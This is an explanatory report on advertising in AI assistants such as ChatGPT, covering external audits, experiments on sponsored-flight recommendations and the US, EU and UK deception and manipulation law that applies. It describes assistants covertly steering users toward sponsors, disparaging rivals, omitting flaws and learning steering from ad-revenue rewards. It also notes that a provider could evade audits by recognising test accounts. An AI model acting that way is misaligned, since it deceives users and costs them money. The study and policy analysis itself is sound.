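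Even with a comparison group, the result could mislead. Companies often start advertising when they launch a product, and reviews and news coverage of the launch could lead ChatGPT to mention them more often whether or not they had paid. The auditor also has to know when a sponsor joined, which outsiders can only guess from when its ads first appear. A cooperative sponsor couldn't help much, because advertisers can't see the queries that OpenAI matches their ads to. According to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI has no plans for reports on individual prompts. Withholding this data protects users' privacy but also denies auditors a source of evidence.

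*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) lists more general weaknesses of outside audits, including unrepresentative samples. New accounts with invented histories may not get the same answers as a real customer of five years. A provider that wanted to hide steering could also try to recognise the test accounts and avoid steering them.

Measurement errors can be just as serious. When Maier and colleagues first repeated the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, models appeared to recommend the sponsored flight only 4.7% of the time, when the original results suggested about 65%. The model judging the replies had reached its token limit before producing a verdict. An auditor who made the same mistake with a real assistant might have concluded that it didn't favor sponsors.

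To check for influence through training, an auditor needs access to the provider's systems. The auditor could read the system prompts and advertiser contracts, and check whether data on clicks and purchases reaches the team that trains the assistant. OpenAI has publicly described part of its system. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), it selects ads separately from writing replies, so a failure of the ad service doesn't delay an answer. This is mildly reassuring, because a reply that doesn't wait for the ad can't depend on which ad is selected, but the model or its instructions could still favor some advertisers.

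Under its policy, OpenAI reviews advertisers, ads and placements, mostly with automated systems. The policy mentions no outside check on the assistant's answers. Advertisers, by contrast, can already use outside measurement companies to help judge whether their ads lead to sales.

### Industry guidance

The advertising industry has begun to offer its own advice. The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) is an American trade body whose members agree to follow privacy principles and undergo annual reviews. In *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, its privacy counsel, Snyder, calls for a "clear and verifiable separation" between an assistant's recommendations and the content companies have paid it to show. He also wants users to understand any affiliate payments behind a recommendation. He wants providers to use the least specific information that will make an ad relevant, and not to turn sensitive conversations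 into lasting profiles.

Snyder criticised OpenAI's placement rules for relying on loosely defined terms such as "sensitive user journeys". The November version is clearer and gives examples, including grief, housing instability and urgent legal jeopardy. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the change, but public criticism of a written policy at least gives a company something specific to fix.

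He also found that OpenAI's disclosures varied. In May, a Volkswagen ad carried a link explaining ads and personalisation, while a Hilton ad did not.

The guidance is a set of non-binding considerations. Three companies that work with ChatGPT's ads (Adobe, Criteo and Kargo) belong to the NAI, and Snyder sees this as a sign that the new market isn't developing entirely outside existing systems of accountability. But the annual reviews cover those companies' privacy practices, and the companies don't write the assistant's answers, so all three could pass even if the assistant gave slanted advice.

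### What users can do themselves

If neither the provider nor an auditor can offer proof, users might protect themselves with software that looks for advertising in an answer. The software could recognise gushing language or a link with an affiliate code, but it would have difficulty detecting bias when an assistant recommends the second-best hotel in neutral language and leaves out the best one.

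False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose 1% of answers contain hidden steering, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of honest answers. In 10,000 answers, it would flag 90 steered ones and 495 honest ones. Only about 15% of its warnings would be right, so most users would soon learn to ignore them.

Asking the assistant a better question may work surprisingly well. In the flight experiment, Maier and colleagues added one of four requests, each at most thirty tokens long, to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models then recommended the expensive sponsored flight.

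| What the customer added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

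The customer's request for a table worked best, although one small IBM model still chose the sponsor 8% of the time. When the company told GPT-4o in its system prompt to serve only the customer, sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request for a table reduced them to zero. These reductions hardly depended on which model judged the replies, although the sponsored-flight rates themselves did.

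The result is less impressive than it looks because the most effective request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight was always the expensive one. Someone choosing a laptop or a surgeon can't rely on price in the same way. The request to ignore sponsorship worked well without mentioning price, so the effect doesn't come only from choosing the cheapest option. But the model was always given both flights. If a provider removed the better option before the list reached the model, even a neutral table would leave it out.

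Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products such as payday loans, and they did not try their requests on the payday loan test. They argue that a person in financial distress is in no position to shop around, and that safety training is the only remaining control. A comparison table might not help anyway, since it could rank payday lenders against one another when the person would be better off with none of them. But safety training isn't the only possible control, because a provider or a legislature could also stop such lenders from paying for recommendations.

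For ordinary purchases, Maier and colleagues recommend teaching people to ask for a comparison, which would cost far less than retraining every assistant. They also expect price-comparison services to limit how biased an assistant can be, as they did for airfares. This would work only if the comparison service takes no commissions itself, and would work best for standard products with published prices.

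People also have to know to ask for a neutral table. Those most likely to ask already suspect that an assistant might favour a sponsor, and they are probably the hardest to mislead. Their caution may do little for anyone else, since a provider could keep slanting its advice to everyone who didn't ask.

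## Laws against deception and how they apply to paid answers

A provider that slants its advice to people who don't ask for a neutral table may be breaking existing law. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Section 5 doesn't mention any specific technology, and over the decades the FTC has applied it to newspapers, television, search engines and social media.

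### The test for deception

The FTC set out its test in a policy statement in 1983. A company deceives consumers if:

1. it makes a representation, leaves something out or engages in some other practice;
2. this is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances; and
3. the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people decide about a product.

The test is whether a practice is likely to deceive customers, so the agency doesn't have to find one who was deceived. It also doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

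The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016), first announced in December 2015, gives the fullest account of how deception law applies to disguised advertising. The FTC considers an ad's "net impression" rather than each sentence on its own, so an ad can mislead people about who is behind it even if every claim about the product is true. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough. When a company aims an ad at a particular group, the FTC asks how reasonable members of that group would understand it. A provider that slanted its answers only for people who seemed to know little about pensions therefore couldn't defend itself by arguing that a financial adviser would have noticed the slant.

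### Search engines and disguised ads

Search engines are the closest precedent. In 2001 the campaign group Commercial Alert complained that seven companies were putting ads into their search results without saying so. The FTC (2002) replied in a staff letter that distinguished paid placement, where a website pays for a higher rank, from paid inclusion, where it pays to be among the sites the search engine draws results from or to have its pages checked more often. Paid inclusion may not affect a site's rank.

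The staff wrote that search engines should clearly label paid placement, because users could reasonably expect them to rank results by relevance. They said paid inclusion needed a prominent disclosure if it distorted the rankings. If it didn't, it might help users by adding sites the search engine would have missed. The letter cited a survey in which 60% of American internet users had never heard that some search engines took fees to list sites more prominently. After learning of the practice, 80% said it was important for search engines to disclose it.

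Eleven of the 12 search sites in the complaint already separated paid rankings from other results, but some used vague labels such as "Resources" or "Spotlight". The staff asked for clearer labels and recommended no formal action.

In 2013 the FTC staff wrote to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones, warning that paid results had become harder to tell from ordinary ones. They mentioned voice assistants and said that the principle would apply to any future form of search. In a covering letter, Engle (2013), the agency's associate director for advertising practices, said that specialised sites could either separate ads from other results or make clear that payment partly determined the results. An assistant that took commission on everything it recommended might try to rely on the second option.

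These letters gave only the staff's view, but the commissioners adopted it in the 2015 statement, which the FTC says they approved by four votes to none. They also made the wording firmer, stating that undisclosed payment is deceptive rather than that it might be, as the staff had written in 2002.

The 2015 statement also describes older cases in which the FTC objected to how ads were disguised rather than to their claims about the product. In 1968 the FTC advised that a newspaper column about local restaurants needed the word "ADVERTISEMENT" because it looked like an independent feature. In the 1990s the agency acted against a bookseller whose mailed ad resembled a review torn from a magazine, with a note attached that read "Try this. It works! J."

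A company has to disclose the payment along with the misleading message, so an assistant that disclosed a sponsorship only when the user asked would do so too late. In 1967 the FTC warned that an ad can imitate an article so closely that the label "advertisement" becomes meaningless. Paid sentences inside an assistant's answer could have the same problem, since only about half the people in the experiment by Tang and colleagues noticed the label.

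### Four answers about running shoes

Suppose a user runs 20 miles a week on roads and asks an assistant which shoes to buy. A shoe company has paid the provider, and the user might get any of these replies:

- (a) an independent answer with a labelled ad for the company's shoe below it;
- (b) an answer that recommends the company's shoe first because it paid, with no label;
- (c) an answer that recommends the shoe and labels it as sponsored, but omits that the sole wears out quickly;
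- (d) an answer with no label and no payment attached to it, from a model that the provider trained on data chosen to favour the company.

The separate ad in (a) is lawful if its claims are true and people can see that it is an ad. The FTC judges a label by whether reasonable consumers recognise the ad as advertising, so a provider can't rely on a label that many of its users miss.

The unlabelled recommendation in (b) is the clearest violation. By putting the shoe first, the assistant implies that the shoe is the best match for the runner, as users expect. They would give the advice less weight if they knew about the payment. The FTC wouldn't have to show that the shoe was worse than its rivals. Its case would be stronger still against OpenAI, because the company's promise of answer independence would be an express false claim, and the agency presumes that express claims are material. A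 provider could still fight the case, because the search precedents are guidance rather than court rulings, and many of the cases about disguised ads ended in settlements.

It is debatable whether omitting the flaw in (c) is deceptive. The label discloses the payment but not the problem with the sole, and advertisers don't normally have to list every weakness of their products. In its 1984 decision on International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel when someone loosened the cap, the FTC treated the company's silence as unfair rather than deceptive. Unfairness is harder to prove, because the agency must show substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits.

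Leaving out a fact can be deceptive if it makes something else in the answer misleading. For example, an assistant that doesn't mention a running shoe's weak sole misleads the user if it calls the shoe "ideal for 20 miles a week". The FTC would have a much weaker case if the assistant said only that the shoe is light and comes in blue.

The FTC might do better to look at what the assistant wrote about the other shoes. In the bookshop experiments, the models added caveats to the unsponsored books, which carried no label. The FTC counts disparaging remarks about a competitor's product as advertising claims. If a provider's instructions led an assistant to disparage a sponsor's rivals in the same way, those descriptions would also be paid advertising, but the user would take them for independent advice.

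The trained preference in (d) would be the hardest to prove. Its nearest precedent is paid inclusion. Suppose the company paid the provider to train the model on 10,000 favourable reviews. If the reviews only taught the model about a shoe it would otherwise have known little about, the FTC staff's reasoning in 2002 suggests that the provider did nothing wrong. If the reviews moved the shoe up the list, the provider should have disclosed the payment prominently. The FTC would have to show that the reviews, and not the shoe's popularity, moved it up, and there may be no model trained without the reviews for comparison.

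An employee's email explaining the choice of data could be stronger evidence than thousands of test conversations, and the FTC can demand such documents. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the agency ordered seven chatbot companies in 2025 to report on their safety practices, use of data and ways of making money, although that inquiry was mainly about children.

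### The proposed statement on steering

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that could make a case like (d) easier to bring, though it wrote the statement for a different purpose. The FTC (2026) said it was concerned about companies that distort the output of AI systems to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives. President Trump had ordered the statement the previous December, and the commissioners voted 2–0 to publish it for comment.

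The FTC argues that people reasonably expect the best possible answer from AI products because companies advertise them as designed to give it. A company that secretly designs its system to pursue something else is, on this argument, deceiving them. Ordinary mistakes aren't deception, because a model can get a fact wrong even when the company intended only accuracy. The FTC also cites a figure that more than 90% of users don't check AI answers any further, according to PPC Land.

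The FTC's draft policy seems to cover steering for a hidden commercial objective as well as an ideological one, even though its examples concern politics, public pressure and state law. *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, quotes the FTC's objection to steering outputs "away from the objectives set by or reasonably expected by users". If a runner wants a suitable shoe and the provider favours a sponsor's, the provider is pursuing a different objective from the runner's. The draft also says the ban on deception applies "[w]hether motivated by profit, shaping public opinion, or anything else", in a passage quoted in *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026). Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, likewise reads the theory as covering "ideological or other objectives".

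The search guidance already covers the unlabelled recommendation, so the statement would add little to the case against it. The statement would help more with the trained preference, because the FTC could ask what the provider designed the model to do instead of tracing a payment to a particular answer. It might also apply to a provider that secretly favoured its own products, which the guidance on paid results doesn't address.

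A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says the company would have to make clear that it was "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. Few providers would want to print such a notice above a list of recommended running shoes, and many might therefore decide not to sell recommendations.

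The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August. A final version would tell companies how the FTC interprets their existing legal duties but wouldn't create new ones, and courts could disagree with that interpretation.

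### What the critics object to

Groups that often disagree about regulation objected to the proposal. TechFreedom, a technology think tank, argues that the FTC has authority over commercial speech, such as advertising, but that most AI answers are not commercial. In 2004 the agency's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he saw no way to do so without evaluating the news itself. The FTC would face the same difficulty if it tried to decide whether a chatbot's account of a war was objective.

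TechFreedom accepts that paid shopping advice is different. Szóka and colleagues write that an answer about products based on a hidden financial interest may "of course" be deceptive, as it would be in a search engine. They also describe a 2021 case in which the FTC sued Agora Financial over a book of advice on type 2 diabetes. The court declined to assess the book's medical claims, partly because the publisher had no commercial interest in anything the book made claims about. A provider that takes a shoe company's money has such an interest when its assistant gives advice about that company's shoes.

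The law is less clear when the user isn't shopping. Someone who asks why they sleep badly may get a long, useful answer with a paid mention of a supplement in the middle. In *Bolger*, a 1983 case about pamphlets on contraception, the Supreme Court considered whether the material was advertising, referred to a specific product and had an economic motive. None of these was enough on its own, but together they supported treating the pamphlets as commercial speech. A paid mention of a named supplement would have all three features. If a model were instead trained to favor supplements in general, its answers might have only the economic motive, and the FTC would have a much weaker case.

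The International Center for Law & Economics thinks competition already disciplines AI companies. It cites Google, which quickly revised its chatbot after the public criticised its ideologically charged false outputs. But people could see what was wrong with those outputs, which they can't do when an assistant secretly steers them toward advertisers' products.

ICLE also argues that a deception case needs a specific false claim about something that matters to consumers, and that the large providers don't promise perfect accuracy. OpenAI, for instance, warns in its terms that outputs "may not always be accurate". That is a reasonable defence for a model's mistakes, but a warning about errors doesn't disclose payments. OpenAI's promise of answer independence is also more specific than its marketing about accuracy, and ICLE accepts that the FTC may bring cases over express claims about a product's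 policies.

The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), they argue that there is no neutral model for a company to depart from, because developers have to choose what a model learns and how it behaves. They also fear that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's answers about vaccines or climate change.

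Their first point is a serious problem for a law against ideological bias, but less of one for a law against paid bias. The FTC needs to know whether the answer would have been different without the payment, not which running shoe is best. When the provider has put the preference in a system prompt, someone can test this by removing the preference and asking again.

The three groups suggest requiring providers to publish their system prompts. The prompts already exist, so a company would not have to say anything new about its values, which may help such a rule survive constitutional limits on compelled speech. Publication would reveal an instruction to favour a sponsor, but not a preference created by training or by amplifying particular neurons.

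Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that people deserve to know when a company has designed an assistant to pursue aims they don't expect, but he wants evidence of what they do expect, such as surveys. He doesn't think the FTC can infer those expectations from slogans like "Meet your thinking partner".

Evidence that hidden commissions on recommendations mislead people should be fairly easy to collect today, but it could become harder to find. If most assistants took commissions and most people assumed they did, a hidden commission would mislead fewer people, and the legal case against it would weaken as the practice became common. The FTC could still act on behalf of a significant minority who expected honest advice, so the protection wouldn't disappear at once.

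### Whether the FTC can override state laws

The FTC also argues that Section 5 overrides state laws that conflict with it, and it names Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. Colorado revised the act in May, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC fears that companies will distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for discrimination, which it considers deceptive if they don't tell users.

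Sayyed replies that a company can obey both laws by changing its outputs and disclosing the change. ICLE knows of no state AI law that prevents a company from also complying with the FTC Act. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that a policy statement lacks the force of law and so can't displace a state's statute. These are strong objections, particularly since the FTC itself says that disclosure can prevent deception. PPC Land notes that the theory is untested in court.

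The dispute could matter for advertising because the states are an obvious alternative if the FTC does nothing. The FTC's theory would pose little threat to a state law requiring assistants to label paid recommendations, since that law would make providers disclose more to users. It would be easier to attack a law that dictated which products assistants recommend.

### The European and British bans

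The European Union has a similar general test, but Annex I of its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also lists practices that are always unlawful. Point 11 bans companies from using editorial content in the media to promote a product without making clear that a trader paid for the promotion. Point 11a, which has applied since May 2022, bans search results that don't clearly disclose advertising or payments made specifically for a higher ranking.

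The list makes cases easier to prove. Under point 11a, an authority has to show that someone paid for the ranking and that the company didn't disclose the payment, but not that the average consumer would have chosen differently.

It is less certain whether an assistant's answer counts as a search result. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology presents them, so when someone asks for running shoes and the assistant lists five in order, that looks very much like a search. The case is harder when someone asks for a marathon training plan and the assistant mentions a shoe unprompted. The general rules against hiding a commercial purpose would still apply, but under those rules the authority would have to show that hiding it was likely to affect consumers' decisions.

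Britain replaced its version of these rules with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025. The act lists 32 practices that are always unfair, including undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content, but has no separate ban on undisclosed paid ranking. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the act, would probably have to treat a hidden payment for ranking as a misleading omission. The CMA took a similar approach under the older rules in 2019, when Booking.com, Expedia and other hotel sites agreed to tell customers if commission affected the order of results.

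The table shows how the running-shoe answers would probably fare.

| Answer | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Labelled separate ad | Lawful if people recognise it | Lawful if the label is clear | Lawful if the label is clear |
| (b) Unlabelled paid first place | Deceptive under the FTC's search guidance | Banned outright if the answer counts as a search result | Probably a misleading omission |
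| (c) Label, but flaw omitted | Arguable, stronger if it creates a half-truth | Arguable under the general rules | Arguable under the general rules |
| (d) Trained preference | May need disclosure, but hard to prove | Banned outright only if the payment was specifically for ranking | Possibly a misleading omission, but hard to prove |

European law therefore adds the most where US law is already clearest. It adds less when a preference is trained into the model, because an authority still has to find the payment and show what it was for. A provider could also describe the payment as a general fee for using the company's data, which point 11a doesn't cover.

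### What deception law depends on

Deception law places little burden on honest companies. A provider that labels its ads and keeps them out of its answers does not need a licence or have to file reports. The law also adapts well, since the FTC could apply much the same reasoning to a restaurant column in 1968 and voice assistants in 2013. However, companies may not know exactly where the limits are until the agency brings a case.

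For users, the weakness of these laws is that an assistant's deception is hard to detect. An outsider who tries an assistant sees its recommendation but not the contract behind it. In contrast, Commercial Alert could see vague labels on a page of search results. The FTC's recent AI cases, which include a "robot lawyer", a weapons scanner and a tool for detecting AI-written text, mostly concerned claims that an outsider could test by trying the product.

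The penalties may also be too small. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can order the company to stop, and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. It can sometimes obtain refunds, but people on a free plan have paid the provider nothing. To remove the profit from hidden steering, a fine would have to be at least

fine = gain ÷ (chance of discovery × chance of proof)

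In the earlier example, a billion steered conversations earned the provider a net $20 million. If the FTC had a 10% chance of discovering the scheme and a 50% chance of then proving it, the fine would have to be $400 million for the expected penalty to equal that gain. An order to stop would let the provider keep the money it had already made, although the publicity could drive users away.

The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, about OpenAI's run rate in October, the maximum would be $5 billion. With the same 5% chance of discovery and proof, the expected fine would be $250 million, more than twelve times the gain. In coordinated cases across several EU countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. Authorities rarely impose the maximum, but even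 if the CMA imposed only a tenth of it, the expected fine would be $25 million, slightly more than the gain.

If the FTC made a rule against undisclosed paid recommendations, it could seek fines the first time a company knowingly broke it. But an FTC official said in January 2026 that there was no appetite for AI rulemaking. The agency had also just set aside an earlier order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. PPC Land reports that the agency cites this decision as a sign of its restraint towards AI.

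The FTC hasn't ruled out every new rule about advertising technology. In September, Newsroom America listed an FTC request for comment on whether the agency should update its rule against impersonation, or take other action, to address ad-optimisation practices that may help scammers. Even if such a change stopped platforms from steering people towards a fake bank, an assistant could still steer them towards a real company that had paid.

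## Rules set in advance on targeting, placement and manipulation

The main argument for setting rules in advance is that deception law can be enforced only after someone notices the deception, and by then a provider may have steered millions of conversations. Barcay (2025), in *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster*, argues for such rules with the example of a 22-year-old who asks an assistant how to impress in a first job interview. The assistant tells her to start by thinking about her clothes. The advice may be sensible, but an assistant might also give it because fashion retailers bring in more ad revenue than career counsellors.

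The answer mentions no product and contains no false claim, so it would be hard to identify anything deceptive in it. Barcay, who heads the American campaign group Center for Humane Technology, adds that the company could end up using the tactic without anyone there having chosen it. A model rewarded for ad revenue could learn by trial and error that talking about clothes leads to sales. Barcay concludes that existing advertising rules are "essentially obsolete".

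That goes too far, because deception law already covers an assistant that recommends a paying company's shoes without labelling the recommendation as an ad, and the FTC doesn't have to prove intent. But the argument is strong where payment affects the subject of a conversation rather than the product recommended. The most direct remedy would be to forbid providers from training assistants on clicks, sales or ad revenue. Barcay asks only for transparency about what companies optimise their systems for. None of the laws below forbids such training outright.

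Privacy International, a British campaign group, was more worried about data. In *From chatbots to adbots* (2024), it warned that chat logs contain highly personal information, such as questions about health, that would be valuable for targeting ads. It also advised readers to be sceptical of OpenAI's stated lack of interest in advertising, since Google, Facebook and Instagram had all started without ads, and ads appeared in ChatGPT 15 months later.

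A ban is also easier to pass before companies sell what it prohibits, because they have less reason to fight it. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app still had no ads on 6 December, though the company was hiring someone to introduce them.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. It contains four rules on advertising that matter here.

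| Rule | Whom it covers | Paid influence it reaches | ChatGPT in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark each ad, name the advertiser and give the main reasons the user sees it | Online platforms | Separate ads, and paid recommendations that count as ads | Probably not covered |
| No ads based on profiling people the company is reasonably certain are minors | Online platforms | Separate ads, and ads targeted elsewhere using conversations | Probably not covered |
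| No ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation | Online platforms | Separate ads, and ads targeted elsewhere using conversations | Probably not covered |
| Keep a public, searchable archive of ads | Very large platforms and search engines | Mainly separate ads | Required by January 2027 |

OpenAI's ads reached Europe on 24 August, when it was still unclear how regulators would approach them (Euronews, *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week*, 2026). A week later, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the category's additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

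The category matters because the labelling rule and both targeting bans apply only to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store what their users post and spread it to the public, as social networks do. As worded, these rules don't cover search engines of any size. The DSA's strictest advertising rules therefore seem not to cover OpenAI's assistant, which has the largest advertising business of any assistant. OpenAI labels its ads anyway, and EU consumer law already prohibits hidden payment for ranking.

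Those rules work better against companies that use conversations to target ads on other services, such as Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat, which are online platforms. If someone in the EU told Meta AI about their depression, Meta could not use that to profile them for an ad on Facebook, even with their consent.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million Europeans who use its search function are only some of its users, and that ChatGPT can answer questions without searching the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". OpenAI must assess risks from its search engine and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system. If it doesn't, an answer about running shoes might be covered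 when ChatGPT looks up reviews but not when it answers without searching.

Besides requiring an archive, the designation will require OpenAI to include its advertising system in its assessment of risks to users, reduce the risks it finds and submit to independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine also think that the EU could later designate ChatGPT as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest technology companies. The test for gatekeepers is harder to meet, but gatekeeper status would, among other things, stop OpenAI from combining personal data across certain services without consent.

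### Consent to ads in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to every assistant, whatever its size or category. A company needs a legal basis to use personal data, which may be the user's consent or the company's own "legitimate interests" if the user's rights don't outweigh them. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on the day the ads arrived, gives people on the Free and Go plans two kinds of advertising with different legal bases:

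- Personalised ads can draw on past chats, reactions to earlier ads and information from advertisers, such as purchases. OpenAI relies on consent for these.
- Generic ads draw on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. OpenAI relies on legitimate interests and doesn't ask for consent.

By October, OpenAI was telling users that personalised ads were "not initially available" in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. It therefore postponed the question of consent by starting with ads that it believes don't require consent.

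"Generic" is an odd word for an ad chosen from a conversation. Someone who has sent forty messages about their marriage in the current chat has revealed far more than someone who types "divorce lawyer" into a search engine. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that no regulator or court has assessed OpenAI's legal basis. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice rejected legitimate interests as a basis for personalised advertising without consent. OpenAI can reply that its generic ads don't use a profile built up over time, but that argument is weaker when the ads are based on a long conversation.

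The GDPR is stricter about data on health, religion, politics and other sensitive subjects. Companies generally need explicit consent to use such data for advertising and cannot rely on legitimate interests instead. OpenAI keeps ads away from personal health conversations under its own policy, but in Europe, showing ads there by mistake could also break the law.

On 17 September 2026 the Regional Court of Cologne applied data protection law to an assistant, ordering the company behind Snapchat in Germany not to use what people tell its chatbot, My AI, for advertising without a legal basis. Rijo (2026), in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*, reports that the court also banned pre-ticked consent boxes and selecting alcohol and gambling by default as ad topics for minors. Snap faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order.

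The consumer federation that brought the case sent Snap a warning in October 2023 and got a ruling almost three years later. The court also tied each ban to a particular screenshot of the app. Under a rule set in advance, the claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled, but somebody still has to enforce the rule, and a company can redesign its screens in the meantime.

### The AI Act and manipulation

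The EU's AI Act has a rule that sounds made for hidden steering. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three further conditions are met:

1. The technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
2. As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
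3. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban, with the same threshold of significant harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply to companies that supply AI systems and to those that use them professionally, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In principle, the bans could apply when advertisers pay to influence an assistant's ranking, wording, omissions or training, because they concern what the system does to people rather than how the provider gets paid.

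In practice the harm threshold excludes most shopping advice. In the bookshop experiments, an assistant told to push sponsored books and never disclose this might well have met the first two conditions. But buying the wrong novel or paying €30 too much for running shoes is not significant harm.

A provider might cause a million such losses, totalling €30 million. The act covers significant harm to a "group of persons" as well as to one person, so a regulator could try to add the losses up. A court might well disagree, since each member would have lost only €30.

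Payday loans are a much stronger case. A provider that took money to recommend them to someone in serious financial trouble could be exploiting that person's economic situation and causing serious financial harm. Persuading someone to stop taking a medicine in favour of a sponsor's supplement could also meet the threshold.

Under the recitals, which explain how to read an EU law, common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. This protects an ordinary labelled ad but not hidden steering, which consumer law may already prohibit. To treat hidden steering as harmful manipulation, the regulator would still have to show significant harm.

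The recitals also say that the provider need not have intended the harm. This helps the rule cover Barcay's example of a model that learns to steer people without being instructed to. But the article itself refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, so a provider could argue that a tactic nobody chose was not purposeful.

A future law, the Digital Fairness Act, might cover the smaller losses. The Commission consulted the public on it between July and October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The consultation covered manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation, all of which could apply to assistants. The European Parliament and national governments would have to agree on a text, which often takes two years or more, and companies would then get time to adapt.

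### Senator Markey's letters

The United States has no comparable federal law, and Congress has mostly asked questions. On 22 January 2026, six days after OpenAI announced its plans for ads, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI and gave them until 12 February to reply (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

The letters covered more kinds of paid influence than most of the laws do. Markey (2026) asked whether the companies would put product placements in answers and whether any commercial agreement would affect how they trained their models. Markey also described a gap in OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of sensitive conversations. A person could discuss a crisis with ChatGPT, see no ad, and then get one based on that discussion the next day. Markey called this kind of spillover "not only possible but predictable".

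OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois responded publicly the next day, saying that ads would help keep the technology free and that principles "designed to protect trust rather than optimize for engagement" would guide the company, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026). In that statement, she answered none of Markey's specific questions. Companies don't have to answer a senator's letter. In an earlier letter to Meta about teenagers and chatbots, Markey (2025) complained that the company had ignored a question he asked in 2023.

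The companies answer some of the questions in later publications, including Anthropic's ad-free pledge and OpenAI's promise that ads will not influence answers. On spillover, OpenAI promises on its help page not to place ads near sensitive topics or give advertisers sensitive information. Neither promise prevents OpenAI itself from using a sensitive chat to choose a later ad.

### American rules for minors and mental health

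Two Senate bills would protect minors. Senator Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act in March, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on 5 August, as his office announced in *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, introduced the CHATBOT Act with one other Republican and two Democrats. That bill would ban using minors' personal data for targeted advertising and require a parent's consent before a minor could open an account, according to the committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026).

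Descriptions of Markey's bill differ on which ads it would ban. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group that supports the bill, says it would ban "advertising to minors in chatbots", while the summary in congress.wiki's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) says it would ban targeted ads. Suppose a 15-year-old asks an assistant about running shoes and an ad for running shoes appears below the answer. A ban on all advertising to minors would forbid that ad, but a ban on targeted advertising might allow it if the law treats an ad matched only to the current chat as untargeted.

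Both versions cover separate ads, but neither clearly covers a preference trained into the model. The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce Markey's bill, and parents could sue, so enforcement would depend less on the FTC's priorities. But committee approval is only an early step, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

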